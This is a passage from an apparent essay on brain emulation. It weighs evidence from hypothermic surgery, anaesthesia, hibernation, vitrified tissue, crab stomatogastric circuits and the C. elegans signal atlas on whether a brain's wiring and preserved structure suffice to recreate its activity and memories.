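Formal testing does find cognitive losses. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, tested patients before and after aortic surgery. Eleven of the 29 who underwent circulatory arrest developed deficits, some of them in memory, but so did 13 of the 33 who did not undergo it. The length of the arrest made no detectable difference.

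A larger trial, GOT ICE, randomly assigned patients to three temperature ranges and tested their cognition before surgery and four weeks afterwards. *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 170 patients whose arrest lasted under 20 minutes. A deficit meant a drop of at least one standard deviation in at least one of five cognitive areas. Deficits occurred in 37 per cent of the group cooled to 20 °C or below, 42 per cent of the middle group, and 43 per cent of the group kept at 24 to 28 °C.

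Cooling alone silences few brains at the warmest of those temperatures. Hughes and colleagues report that in earlier operations at a median of 25.7 °C, no patient had a flat EEG when the arrest began, though 45 per cent briefly lost activity once the blood stopped. So the patients whose brains were most likely to fall silent did no worse than the others, and in the full trial they did somewhat better on one kind of verbal memory. The silence is therefore an unlikely cause of the deficits, and surgery, anaesthesia and the heart-lung machine are more likely causes. The comparison is indirect, however, because the trial sorted patients by temperature and not by EEG, and the surgeons kept some cold blood flowing to the brain in all three groups.

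A smaller randomized trial, reported by HealthDay, did compare stopped with continued blood flow in 74 patients having clots removed from the arteries of their lungs. Of these, 35 had circulatory arrests of up to 20 minutes at 20 °C. The other 39, whose brains kept receiving blood, had no extra cognitive benefit.

None of these tests covers old memories, such as the patient's wedding or first job. In a typical memory test, a patient learns a list of words and repeats it, which measures the ability to form new memories. The evidence that old memories survive is mostly that patients recognize their families and go back to work, and that nobody reports the wholesale amnesia we would expect if the state claim were true. This evidence is informal, but a loss on that scale would be hard to miss.

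### Anaesthetics and hibernation

A large enough dose of an anaesthetic can also flatten the EEG, as cold can, but at body temperature and with blood still flowing, so lack of oxygen does not confound the result. Matta, Mayberg and Lam (1995) gave surgical patients enough propofol to flatten the EEG, but they were studying how other anaesthetics affect the brain's blood vessels and were not testing memory.

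Shortal, Hickman and colleagues (2019), in *Duration of EEG suppression does not predict recovery time or degree of cognitive impairment after general anaesthesia in human volunteers*, kept 27 healthy people under deep isoflurane anaesthesia for three hours and tested them afterwards. The time each person's EEG spent flat varied widely, but it didn't predict how long they took to wake or how much worse they did on tests of attention and speed. The flat stretches came between bursts of activity, though, so this is weaker evidence about continuous silence than the cold operations provide.

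Hibernating mammals have much longer quiet periods. An Arctic ground squirrel's body can cool to below 0 °C, and its EEG stays nearly flat for up to three weeks at a time, between warm spells of less than a day. Clemens, Heldmaier and Exner (2009), in *Keep cool*, found that Alpine marmots still performed trained tasks after about six months of hibernation, and Ruczyński and Siemers (2011) found no memory loss in bats that had learned a maze. But when Millesi, Prossinger and colleagues (2001) trained ground squirrels on a maze and a feeding device in summer, those that then hibernated did worse on both in spring than those that had stayed warm. The hibernators could still tell familiar squirrels from strangers.

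Silence may not have caused that loss either, because hibernation also changes the wiring. In ground squirrels, the branches that receive signals in hippocampal neurons shrink during torpor and regrow within hours of rewarming. A memory could fade because some of its synapses did not come back as they were.

### Worms and mouse brains in glass

All of these brains were still liquid, and some of their neurons may have kept firing. Neurons can't fire in a vitrified brain, because the brain has turned to glass and its molecules can no longer move around. Vitrification replaces much of the water in tissue with chemicals that prevent ice, then cools the tissue so fast that it becomes solid without forming crystals.

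In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Vita-More and Barranco tested whether a memory could survive vitrification. They exposed newly hatched worms to the almond smell of benzaldehyde, vitrified them at the next larval stage, revived them, and tested them as adults. The worms still had the learned response to the smell. In *Use of fine capillaries for cryopreservation of Caenorhabditis elegans by vitrification* (2023), Barranco, Cabo-Ruiz and Risco reported a gentler method, with recovery rates of 98.5 per cent for larvae and 84.3 per cent for adults. They also found that long-term memory survived.

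If the result is right, it is the clearest refutation of the state claim for any animal, because it combines a complete stop in neural activity with a test of a specific memory. But Barranco took part in both studies, and *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with the 2015 paper, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the 2015 work. A preference for one smell in an animal with 302 neurons is also far simpler than a person's memories of their life.

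The best mammalian evidence comes from *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut slices of adult mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick, soaked them in increasingly strong solutions of protective chemicals, and cooled them to −196 °C on a copper block. The slices stayed in the glass state for ten minutes to seven days. After rewarming, neurons in the hippocampus again received spontaneous signals from one another at the same rate as in fresh slices.

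The synapses could also still change. German and colleagues stimulated one well-studied pathway with rapid pulses, which in healthy tissue strengthens its synapses for hours. Nearly an hour later, responses were at 138 per cent of their starting size in the vitrified slices and 158 per cent in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but with groups of seven and eight slices, the experiment was too small to show that the two were equal. A second type of synapse strengthened more in the vitrified tissue than in the controls, to 148 per cent compared with 125. The vitrified tissue used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. Oxygen use fell nearly as much in slices exposed to the chemicals without the deep cooling, so the chemicals seem to do most of the harm.

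The researchers also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, kept them at −140 °C for up to eight days, and then sliced them. Only about one attempt in three produced usable tissue, and the reported measurements come from those successes. The balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals was close to normal, and the team saw no seizure-like firing in any recording.

No mouse woke up, and brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours in any case. The strengthening of synapses shows that the tissue could store something new, but the experiment didn't test whether it still held anything the mouse had learned. In *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?*, Nautilus asked German whether rewarmed cells could have kept their memories. German replied, "That would be expected, although we didn't show it directly." *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports near-normal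 activity in rewarmed clumps of lab-grown human tissue, but this tissue had no memories before it was cooled.

### The argument from silence

German told Nautilus that people recover from circulatory arrest, anaesthesia and epileptic seizures, and that activity has now restarted in tissue that had been solid. He uses these cases to argue against the view that the brain must always stay active and can never work as before once it stops. Researchers who preserve brains conclude from this that if memory and personality survive a complete stop, they must be in the brain's structure, so preserving that structure well enough preserves the person.

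A brain with a flat EEG may not be completely silent. Scalp electrodes detect activity only when many cortical neurons produce it together, and they detect deeper activity poorly. Kroeger, Florea and Amzica (2013), in *Human Brain Activity Patterns beyond the Isoelectric Line of Extreme Deep Coma*, gave cats more anaesthetic after their EEG had gone flat. The hippocampus began to produce a new kind of wave, which then spread to the cortex. The researchers had first noticed similar waves in a patient in a deep coma.

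In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), Ross, Jan and colleagues looked for brain activity during the arrest itself. They recruited 36 patients, put electrodes on their foreheads, and played them the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. Only nine EEG recordings were usable, and three of those showed slow delta waves, typical of deep sleep, while the circulation was stopped. In all three, the trace was flat just before and just after the arrest, which is odd if the waves came from the brain, since stopping its blood supply should not restart its activity. None of the 35 patients interviewed later could recall the words. Three patients named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind, which Ross and colleagues treat as possible unconscious learning. But apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits anyone would name, and there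 was no comparison group to show how often people name them without having heard the words.

Even if some neurons keep firing, it's hard to see how they could hold a lifetime of memories. Once cold pushes the toy population's firing rate below its threshold, its record is lost, and a few stray spikes won't restore it. Every lasting memory stored this way would need its own group of neurons to keep firing above its threshold, at temperatures where a nerve signal from the wrist can't reach the cortex.

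A more serious problem is that cold preserves much more than structure. Brain chemistry slows by a factor of about 2.3 for every 10 °C of cooling, so at 18 °C it runs roughly five times slower than at 37 °C. A 30-minute arrest therefore allows only about six minutes' worth of normal chemical change. The leftover calcium in Mongillo's model of working memory would still fade within a minute, but enzymes that stay active for an hour after learning could easily last through the operation. Worms normally forget what they have learned about a smell in two or three hours, but keeping them on ice slows the forgetting, as Tran describes in *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory*. Vitrification goes further, because it can lock a protein's chemical state in place along with its position. These cases therefore show that memory can survive without firing, but not that it can survive without slow chemical states,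 some of which a scan might fail to record.

The operations also reveal little about recent memories, which may not yet have been stored in the synapses. Patients receive anaesthetics, and often sedatives that cause amnesia, well before the cooling starts. If someone can't remember the last hour before surgery, the drugs are as likely to be the cause as the brain's silence.

For lasting traits, though, this evidence counts strongly against the state claim, and Sandberg and Bostrom's "very unlikely" is better supported now than it was in 2008. A defender could still argue that some trait depends on activity that cold reduces but never stops, or that memory tests are too crude to detect what disappears, but nobody has found such a trait.

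But the evidence does almost nothing to settle the calibration claim. In the four-part model, cooling erases much of x but leaves W and p unchanged. When the patient warms up, every neuron still has its own ion channels and every synapse its own receptors, so nobody has to work out their settings. An emulator has to get those values from a scan or from recordings. The toy population's threshold would survive cooling unchanged, but a modeller who knew only the wiring would still have to determine it. Brain-preservation researchers can reply that the threshold has a physical basis that good preservation would keep. That may well be true, but the threshold's survival through an operation doesn't show that anyone can measure it.

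### Starting an emulation without a recorded state

A builder who has good values for W and p but no recording of the original's activity still needs to give the model a starting value for every part of x.

Voltages are probably the easiest to restore. In German's rewarmed slices, one type of hippocampal neuron returned to an average of −74.8 millivolts, compared with −74.7 in fresh slices, because pumps and channels in the membrane pull the voltage back to its resting value. An emulation with correct channels would do the same from any reasonable starting point. It should not start every neuron at exactly the same voltage, because the neurons could then fire together, and a large synchronized volley can set off a seizure. Modellers usually randomize the starting voltages and ignore the first part of the run. Their influence should fade quickly, as it did in the simulated cortex of Nolte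 and colleagues.

Neuromodulators need more care, because their levels change over minutes or hours and determine whether the whole brain is awake, asleep or somewhere in between. A builder could start with levels typical of other people in deep sleep or quiet wakefulness, then let the emulation's own cells take over their release. In the toy population, with w still at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the input u can now represent a steady background drive from the rest of the brain, including the effect of neuromodulators. This drive adds to the population's own feedback. If u reaches 0.5, the drive alone turns the population on, so the silent state disappears. If u falls below −0.5, even full activity can't reach the threshold, so the active state disappears. Between these limits both states exist, but u changes how easily the population switches between them. At u = 0.3, a disturbance that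 raises r to 0.2 is enough to switch it on, instead of the 0.5 needed with no drive. An error in the background level can therefore make a correctly copied circuit far too excitable or, if the error is large enough, remove a state the circuit needs.

Sensory input presents a similar problem. A brain constantly receives signals from the lungs, heart, gut and muscles as well as the eyes and ears, and a model that received none of them would be in a condition no living brain has been in. The builder would have to simulate at least enough of a body to supply these signals.

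Living brains don't always restart smoothly. Brunberg, Reilly and Doty (1974), in *Central Nervous System Consequences in Infants of Cardiac Surgery Using Deep Hypothermia*, examined 22 infants who survived surgery with circulatory arrest. Two had seizures within days and four developed involuntary writhing movements, although 16 of the 22 had shown neurological or developmental problems before the operation. The builder of an emulation could reduce the risk by imitating the slower parts of rewarming, starting with weak connections and little input, then strengthening both while watching for runaway firing or a return to silence. The builder could also save the model's state and go back to it if something went wrong, which a surgeon can't do.

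Tuning a model only until its activity looks healthy, with no seizures or silence, could make it less like the person it was meant to copy, because almost everyone has healthy activity. A safer check is to leave the parameters alone and start several copies from different random voltages and plausible neuromodulator levels. If they settle into the same habits and recall the same childhood, the missing recording did not matter for those traits. If one copy remembers something that another never can, the starting state mattered more than the surgical evidence suggests.

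## Can the same wiring produce different firing patterns?

Surgical patients keep their ion channels and receptors as well as their wiring, so studying them can't show what the wiring determines by itself. That requires a circuit whose connections are fully known and whose other properties researchers can change. Neuroscientists have had such a circuit since the early 1980s, in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

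### Two rhythms from about 30 neurons

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of a crustacean's stomach, and it keeps working for hours in a dish of cold saline. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, repeats about once a second in the crab and normally runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm, which chews food, repeats every 6 to 10 seconds and needs signals from outside the ganglion to start.

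A pacemaker neuron, AB, starts the pyloric rhythm by firing bursts of spikes on its own. Gap junctions link it to two PD neurons, which burst along with it. Together they inhibit two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP and PY rebound and fire, because the low voltage during inhibition primes some of their ion channels. LP recovers first because slower-acting synapses keep PY inhibited for longer. PY then fires and helps silence LP, until the next AB burst silences both.

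All the chemical synapses between these neurons are inhibitory, so the wiring diagram doesn't explain why any of them fire. They fire because of their ion channels. Sharp, Skinner and Marder (1996) showed how much the channels matter, using two neurons from the ganglion that aren't normally connected. A computer measured each cell's voltage and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have supplied, and the two cells began to fire in turn. Altering either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of one ion current greatly changed the period of this rhythm, even though the wiring diagram was still two neurons that inhibit each other.

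### How a chemical changes the rhythm

Neuromodulators make changes of this kind in a living animal. They bind to receptors that set off chemical reactions inside the cell, which change how its ion channels open or how strongly its synapses act. The effects last from seconds to hours. More than 30 substances modulate the stomatogastric ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022). The review *Dopamine* describes how one of them, dopamine, affects several potassium currents in the pyloric neurons, the strength of their synapses and where on the axon spikes begin.

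Without modulators, the circuit may not work. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz cut the nerves that carry modulators to the crab's ganglion (*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, 2024). Seven of 19 preparations then lost a proper pyloric rhythm. It returned when the researchers bathed the ganglion in the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide.

The same peptide can make a neuron join a second rhythm. LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, but with the peptide present, LPG also produces long, slow bursts in time with the gastric mill. In *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity*, Fahoum and Blitz (2021) tested whether other neurons were imposing the slow bursts by silencing the pacemakers and blocking or silencing LPG's other inputs. The fast bursts stopped, but the slow ones continued, and their timing changed when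 the researchers shifted LPG's voltage. So LPG's connections tie it to the pyloric rhythm, while the peptide lets it generate the slow bursts itself. In *Multiple Intrinsic Membrane Properties are Modulated in a Switch from Single- to Dual-Network Activity*, Snyder and Blitz found that several of the cell's electrical properties change during the switch.

A modulator's effect can also depend on what else is in the blood. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) found in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* that a low dose of Gly¹-SIFamide in plain saline started the chewing rhythm only occasionally. They also found that hormones associated with a crab's feeding state adjust the circuit's response.

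The same happens in animals other than crustaceans. Worms have a dense network of neuropeptide signals. In the vertebrate retina, dopamine released around dawn closes gap junctions, which reduces the influence of the cells used for night vision. Marder's review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) describes the connectome as a "minimal structure" from which the chemical environment forms the circuits that produce behaviour.

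In the four-part model, the amount of a modulator is part of the state x, but the modulator acts by changing properties such as the threshold. LPG and its neighbours respond differently to the same peptide, so starting an emulation with typical modulator levels is not enough. The builder also has to know what each modulator does to each kind of cell.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

If so much depends on the properties of individual neurons, a builder needs to know how accurately to copy them. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the pyloric circuit to three model cells, one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. Seven synapses connected them. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from zero up to a level that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage.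 The researchers also made five versions of the AB/PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of each ion current. They then ran every combination:

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits

In about 4 million of these, or 20 per cent, the three cells burst in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and her colleagues took 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and required all of them to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

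Those circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a set of channels or a synapse. In one pair of circuits with almost identical rhythms, all the conductances that the researchers compared differed at least threefold. Because a synapse could have zero strength, some working circuits lacked a connection that others had.

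Conversely, circuits in the survey with identical synaptic strengths behaved very differently when their neurons differed. This finding matters more for a connectome, because even a perfect measurement of every synapse would not have distinguished these circuits. With one set of strengths, Prinz and colleagues show a normal rhythm, an irregular one, one with LP and PY in the wrong order, one in which PY bursts only every other cycle, and one in which LP fires continuously while the other cells stay silent.

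About 98% of the circuits in this collection were bad. That figure depends on the range of values the researchers chose, and they had already selected neurons that behaved plausibly in isolation, so it isn't an estimate of the odds for a real brain. A later study of a similar model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), reports that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. This is a problem for anyone relying on a connectome, because electron microscopy shows synapses much better than it shows channels.

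The 2004 survey shows which circuits could work, but real lobsters might use only a small part of that range. Nowotny and Rabinovich raised this objection in *Models Wagging the Dog* and concluded that the question was open. Prinz and her colleagues had pointed out that fewer circuits would pass if each also had to work under every modulator. Measurements from animals have since partly supported the survey. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) compared LP neurons from different crabs and found that three potassium currents varied two- to fourfold. Two of the three potassium conductances in the model LP neurons varied about as much. The model's synaptic strengths varied about a hundredfold, and the crab measurements don't show whether real synapses vary that much.

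The variation is also a problem for Seung's "parts list", which would give every neuron of a type the same electrical model. Averaging over many animals may not help. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) collected model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, then built a neuron with the average of their conductances, which fired three spikes per burst. The combinations of conductances that produced one spike lay along a curve, and the average of points on a curve can fall well away from it. So even if recordings from other brains are enough, as the weak form of the calibration claim holds, they have to provide more than a table of averages, and something in the preserved brain has to indicate which combination its neurons had.

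### Alike until something changes

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when many different parameter settings can give the same output. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain how it arises in a single cell. They reduce the effects of a model neuron's ion channels on its voltage near the firing threshold to three numbers, one each for fast, slow and very slow effects. These numbers capture most of how the neuron fires without external input. A neuron with eight conductances can therefore vary in about five independent ways while its firing stays much the same, and infinitely many settings are compatible with a record of its spike times.

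This helps with emulation, because a builder doesn't have to match every channel exactly to get normal activity. But circuits with the same normal activity may respond differently to new conditions.

The self-exciting population from the toy model can show both effects. With no outside input, it stays on if wr is at least as large as the threshold θ, so only the ratio θ/w matters. A population with w = 1 and θ = 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like one with w = 3 and θ = 1.5. Both have stable states at 0 and 1, switch at r = 0.5, and recover from a disturbance at the same speed. If a modulator then adds a steady drive of u = 0.6 to each, the population with the threshold of 0.5 turns on by itself, while the one with the threshold of 1.5 stays silent. No one could have predicted this difference from recordings of r made before the modulator arrived.

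Something similar happens in crabs. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) warmed ganglia from different animals. Between 7 and 23 °C the rhythm sped up, but its phases kept the same relative timing in every crab. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (2021) reports that the coordination between the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms also persists with warming. Above 23 °C, Tang and colleagues saw the timing vary much more between crabs. At extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down, but it recovered on cooling.

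Drugs and modulators can also expose hidden differences between circuits. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009) built two-cell circuits from crab neurons and artificial synapses, and applied either serotonin or oxotremorine, a drug that imitates acetylcholine. Both made the rhythm faster on average, but some circuits responded differently. Animals may be more consistent than this suggests, because their neurons receive many modulators at once. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024), moderate doses of combined modulators made the pyloric rhythms of different crabs more alike.

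An emulation tuned to reproduce someone's ordinary brain activity could therefore be wrong about how that person reacts to a fever, a sleepless night or a sedative. Researchers can catch this with a perturbation test, which checks whether a model predicts the effect of an intervention that wasn't used to build it.

### Changing gait without rewiring

Degeneracy also makes it harder to understand how animals switch rhythms reliably, if each animal's neurons respond differently to the same modulator. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated four-legged animal. Each leg has its own motor neuron. Two groups of other neurons inhibit the motor neurons, one for galloping and one for trotting. A modulator changes the gait by switching one group from bursting to steady firing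 and the other from steady firing to bursting, while the connections stay the same.

The researchers built 200 of these networks with the same wiring and synaptic strengths but ion-channel conductances that varied up to fivefold. All 200 switched from gallop to trot. The simulated modulator adjusts each neuron's channels until the cell reaches the required kind of firing, because a fixed dose would not have been reliable. This adjustment uses the same three-number summary as Brandoit and colleagues.

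The wiring still mattered, because when only one neuron produced each gait, an argument from symmetry ruled out a stable gallop, and none of 20 simulations from different starting voltages produced one. The gaits became possible with two neurons for each, inhibiting one another. In this model the connectome determines which gaits are possible, and the modulator selects which of them occurs. The method works partly because the simulated modulator can respond to each neuron's actual conductances. Anyone building an emulation would have to find those out, and nobody has shown that an animal's modulators adjust neurons in quite this way.

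### Learning without new connections

Experience can also change a neuron's intrinsic excitability. After a burst of spikes, some potassium channels stay open and hold the neuron's voltage down for a while. If fewer of them open, the neuron fires more spikes in response to the same input, even though it has the same synapses.

Moyer, Thompson and Disterhoft (1996) trained rabbits to blink at a tone that came shortly before a puff of air to the eye, then recorded from slices of their hippocampus. Neurons from trained rabbits had a smaller dip in voltage after each burst and kept firing longer. The change was largest about a day after learning and disappeared within a week, but the rabbits still blinked at the tone. Higher excitability probably helped the rabbits form the memory rather than storing it permanently.

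In pond snails the change lasts longer. Kemenes, Straub and colleagues (2006) gave snails a single lesson that paired a chemical with sugar. Between 16 and 24 hours later, the voltage of certain modulatory neurons rose and stayed raised for as long as the memory lasted. These neurons make the feeding circuit easier to activate. Synapses in the feeding circuit changed too, but the rise in voltage did not depend on them. A connectome of the trained snail could miss this part of the memory.

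Neurons also adjust their ion channels to keep their activity stable. If modulators can't reach a lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, the pyloric rhythm stops, but it can return without them over the following days. *Network stability from activity-dependent regulation of neuronal conductances* attributes this kind of recovery to changes in the neurons' ion channels. A circuit with the same wiring and no modulators can therefore be silent one day and rhythmic a few days later.

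Excitability can probably store much less information than synapses can. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had 26 distinguishable levels of excitability, the number Bartol and colleagues estimated for synaptic strengths, each would store 4.7 bits. The total would be about 50 gigabytes, compared with 59 terabytes for the synapses. The real figure could be several times higher, because a neuron has many kinds of channel and can vary them from branch to branch. But one wrong threshold can remove a stable state, as it did in the toy population, so errors in excitability could make much of the information in the synapses unusable.

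### Necessary but not enough

The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann, who works on worms, and Eve Marder, who has spent her career on the stomatogastric ganglion, argue that a connectome is necessary for understanding a circuit but can't explain it alone. Marder learned from experience that recordings alone can be just as ambiguous. In *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015), she recalls that she and Judith Eisen found nine possible circuits joining AB, PD and LP, all consistent with their recordings. They had to kill individual neurons with light to identify the right circuit. LP inhibits PD, and the effect reaches AB through the gap junctions, so LP had only appeared to inhibit AB directly.

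The argument that wiring is insufficient rests on modulators, ion channels and parallel pathways (multiple routes by which one neuron can affect another). Marder describes a five-neuron model in which a central cell can follow either a fast or a slow rhythm. Three changes, each to a different set of synapses, produce almost the same switch between rhythms. In real circuits, modulators can also keep a synapse that is visible under a microscope from having any effect until conditions change. Bargmann and Marder therefore argue that a wiring diagram represents many possible circuits, and that anatomy alone doesn't show which one is operating.

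A supporter of emulation can accept all of this. Bargmann and Marder want to understand how circuits work, but an emulation only has to copy them. Every difference between these circuits also has a physical basis. Neurons respond to a peptide because they have receptors for it, and a conductance depends on the number of channels in the membrane. Receptors, channels and transmitters are part of the brain's structure, just as synapses are. On this view, the crab's ganglion shows that a scan must include molecules as well as wiring, but it doesn't show that anyone must record the brain's activity.

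That reply is right that the stomatogastric ganglion refutes the idea that a bare connectome determines a brain's activity. But the ganglion doesn't support the state claim, because the pyloric rhythm restarts by itself once the right modulators return. The calibration claim is harder to dismiss, because some of these properties may depend on small chemical changes to a channel as well as on the number of channels, and a scan would have to detect both.

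Some combinations of properties also have to be measured more accurately than others. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) fitted 31 parameters of a pyloric model. The rhythm survived large changes as long as the parameters changed together in the right way, but much smaller changes in other combinations destroyed it. An error of 20 per cent in one channel might therefore ruin the rhythm unless another channel compensates for it. A molecular scan would have to get those combinations right, and measuring each channel separately doesn't guarantee that.

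## How well does the worm's wiring diagram predict its activity?

The crab's ganglion is only a small part of its nervous system, but researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s entire nervous system, all 302 neurons, since 1986. Every worm has the same neurons, and the connections between them are largely the same from worm to worm, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. If a connectome were enough for an emulation, someone should have emulated the worm by now, but no attempt has won general acceptance.

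### Worms in software

Shlizerman and Kim presented one attempt, Dynamic Worm, at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019). It joins the wiring of 279 neurons to simulated muscles and a body, and it produces worm-like movement when its builders inject current into some neurons. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses a more detailed model, with 302 neurons divided into compartments and 6,702 synapses. Its builders tested it on four scenarios, including forward crawling, and counted a behaviour as reproduced if most of the neurons associated with it became strongly active. That test is lenient and, judging by the pyloric circuits, many wrong parameter settings could pass it.

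Most worm models combine accurate wiring with largely invented neuron properties. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* attributes this to a lack of data. Nobody has measured the electrical properties of most worm neurons, so modellers usually give them all the same ones, although real worm neurons behave in many different ways. Many signal with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes. In terms of the four-part model, we know the worm's W well but have to guess most of p.

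Modellers also lacked good data to test their guesses. In 2021, when researchers first compared recordings of identified neurons with the connectome, they found no correlation between the neurons' activity and their wiring, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But those recordings showed only which neurons were active together, not which neurons were driving the others.

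### One neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma, Dvali and Leifer measured cause and effect directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium sensor and coloured labels to tell the neurons apart. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second and recorded responses in the rest of the head. The worms were awake but held still. The head has 188 neurons and a 40-minute session allows only about 80 stimulations, so they pooled results from 113 worms.

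The pooled atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. The researchers measured each pair between one and 59 times. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent of those covered, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The researchers call these pairs functionally connected.

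Neurons joined by a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between two neurons got longer. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no response.

A synapse count describes only the direct link between two neurons, but a signal can also travel between them through other neurons. For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network and stimulated each neuron in it. They based the strength of each connection on its synapse count, inferred its sign from gene expression, and used common assumptions for the rest. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the fit across all pairs was poor, with an R² below zero. Perfect predictions would give an R² of 1, and a value below zero means the predictions were less accurate than giving every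 pair the average response.

The researchers then used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

They also tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts alone did badly, and the anatomical simulation did somewhat better. A simulation that ignored the wiring and combined the measured responses to work out how activity in one neuron would affect the others did best. It did so well partly because they chose the six neurons whose stimulation gave the best match. Even so, the recordings of spontaneous activity came from different worms, without the light-sensitive protein, so the measured responses applied to some extent beyond the worms they came from.

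### Signals outside the synapses

Some of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides and other chemicals that neurons release outside their synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that impairs this release. They found a smaller proportion of functional connections, and the anatomical model fitted the remaining responses better than it fitted those of normal worms.

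The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the anatomical model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to these cells depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

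A wider search found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. That is about 4 per cent of the 1,310, but it is a minimum because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. These signals were about as fast as the others, so some neuropeptides can carry fast signals as well as modulate circuits.

Far more pairs of neurons could communicate this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* identifies 92 combinations of peptide and receptor genes. It links two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other makes a matching receptor, and their branches run through the same bundle. Even with this limit on distance, the map contains about 34 per cent of all possible links, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Only 5 per cent of the pairs linked by peptides also have a chemical synapse. The map shows which signals are possible,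 but not how strong they are or when neurons send them.

These results are less of a problem for annotated structure than for a bare connectome, because building the peptide map required no recordings of the worm's activity. A scan that identified peptides and receptors could in principle produce a similar map for an individual worm.

### Why the two maps differ

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall organization of the wiring with that of the measured signals. A statistical method sorted the head's neurons into groups with similar patterns of connection, producing 20 groups from the wiring and six from the signals. The two sets of groups scored 0.105 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding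 organ. Its neurons have almost no synapses with the rest of the nervous system and formed their own group in both maps.

The two maps also differed in their most connected neurons. Sixteen neurons formed a tightly linked set of hubs in the signalling map, but only two of them, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backwards, were also hubs in the wiring. Across all neurons, the number of connections a neuron had in one map correlated only weakly with its number in the other (0.22). Uneven sampling may have lowered this correlation, because neurons observed more often tended to have more measured connections. Anatomical hubs can still matter. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which hub neurons were strongly associated with brain-wide activity patterns, and inhibiting several of them disrupted those patterns.

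It's tempting to conclude that the wiring doesn't determine the signals, but the two maps would differ even if it did. Suppose each neuron's activity decays by itself and otherwise depends on the sum of its inputs:

dx/dt = −x + Mx + u

Here M holds the strength and sign of every direct connection, and u is the stimulation. If u stays constant and the activity settles, then dx/dt = 0 and x = u + Mx. Substituting this expression for x into itself repeatedly gives:

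x = u + Mu + M²u + M³u + …

The sum converges as long as the connections aren't too strong. The term Mu is the effect of direct connections, M²u is the effect of two-step routes, and so on. A connectome shows which entries of M can be nonzero, while an experiment like the atlas measures something closer to the whole sum.

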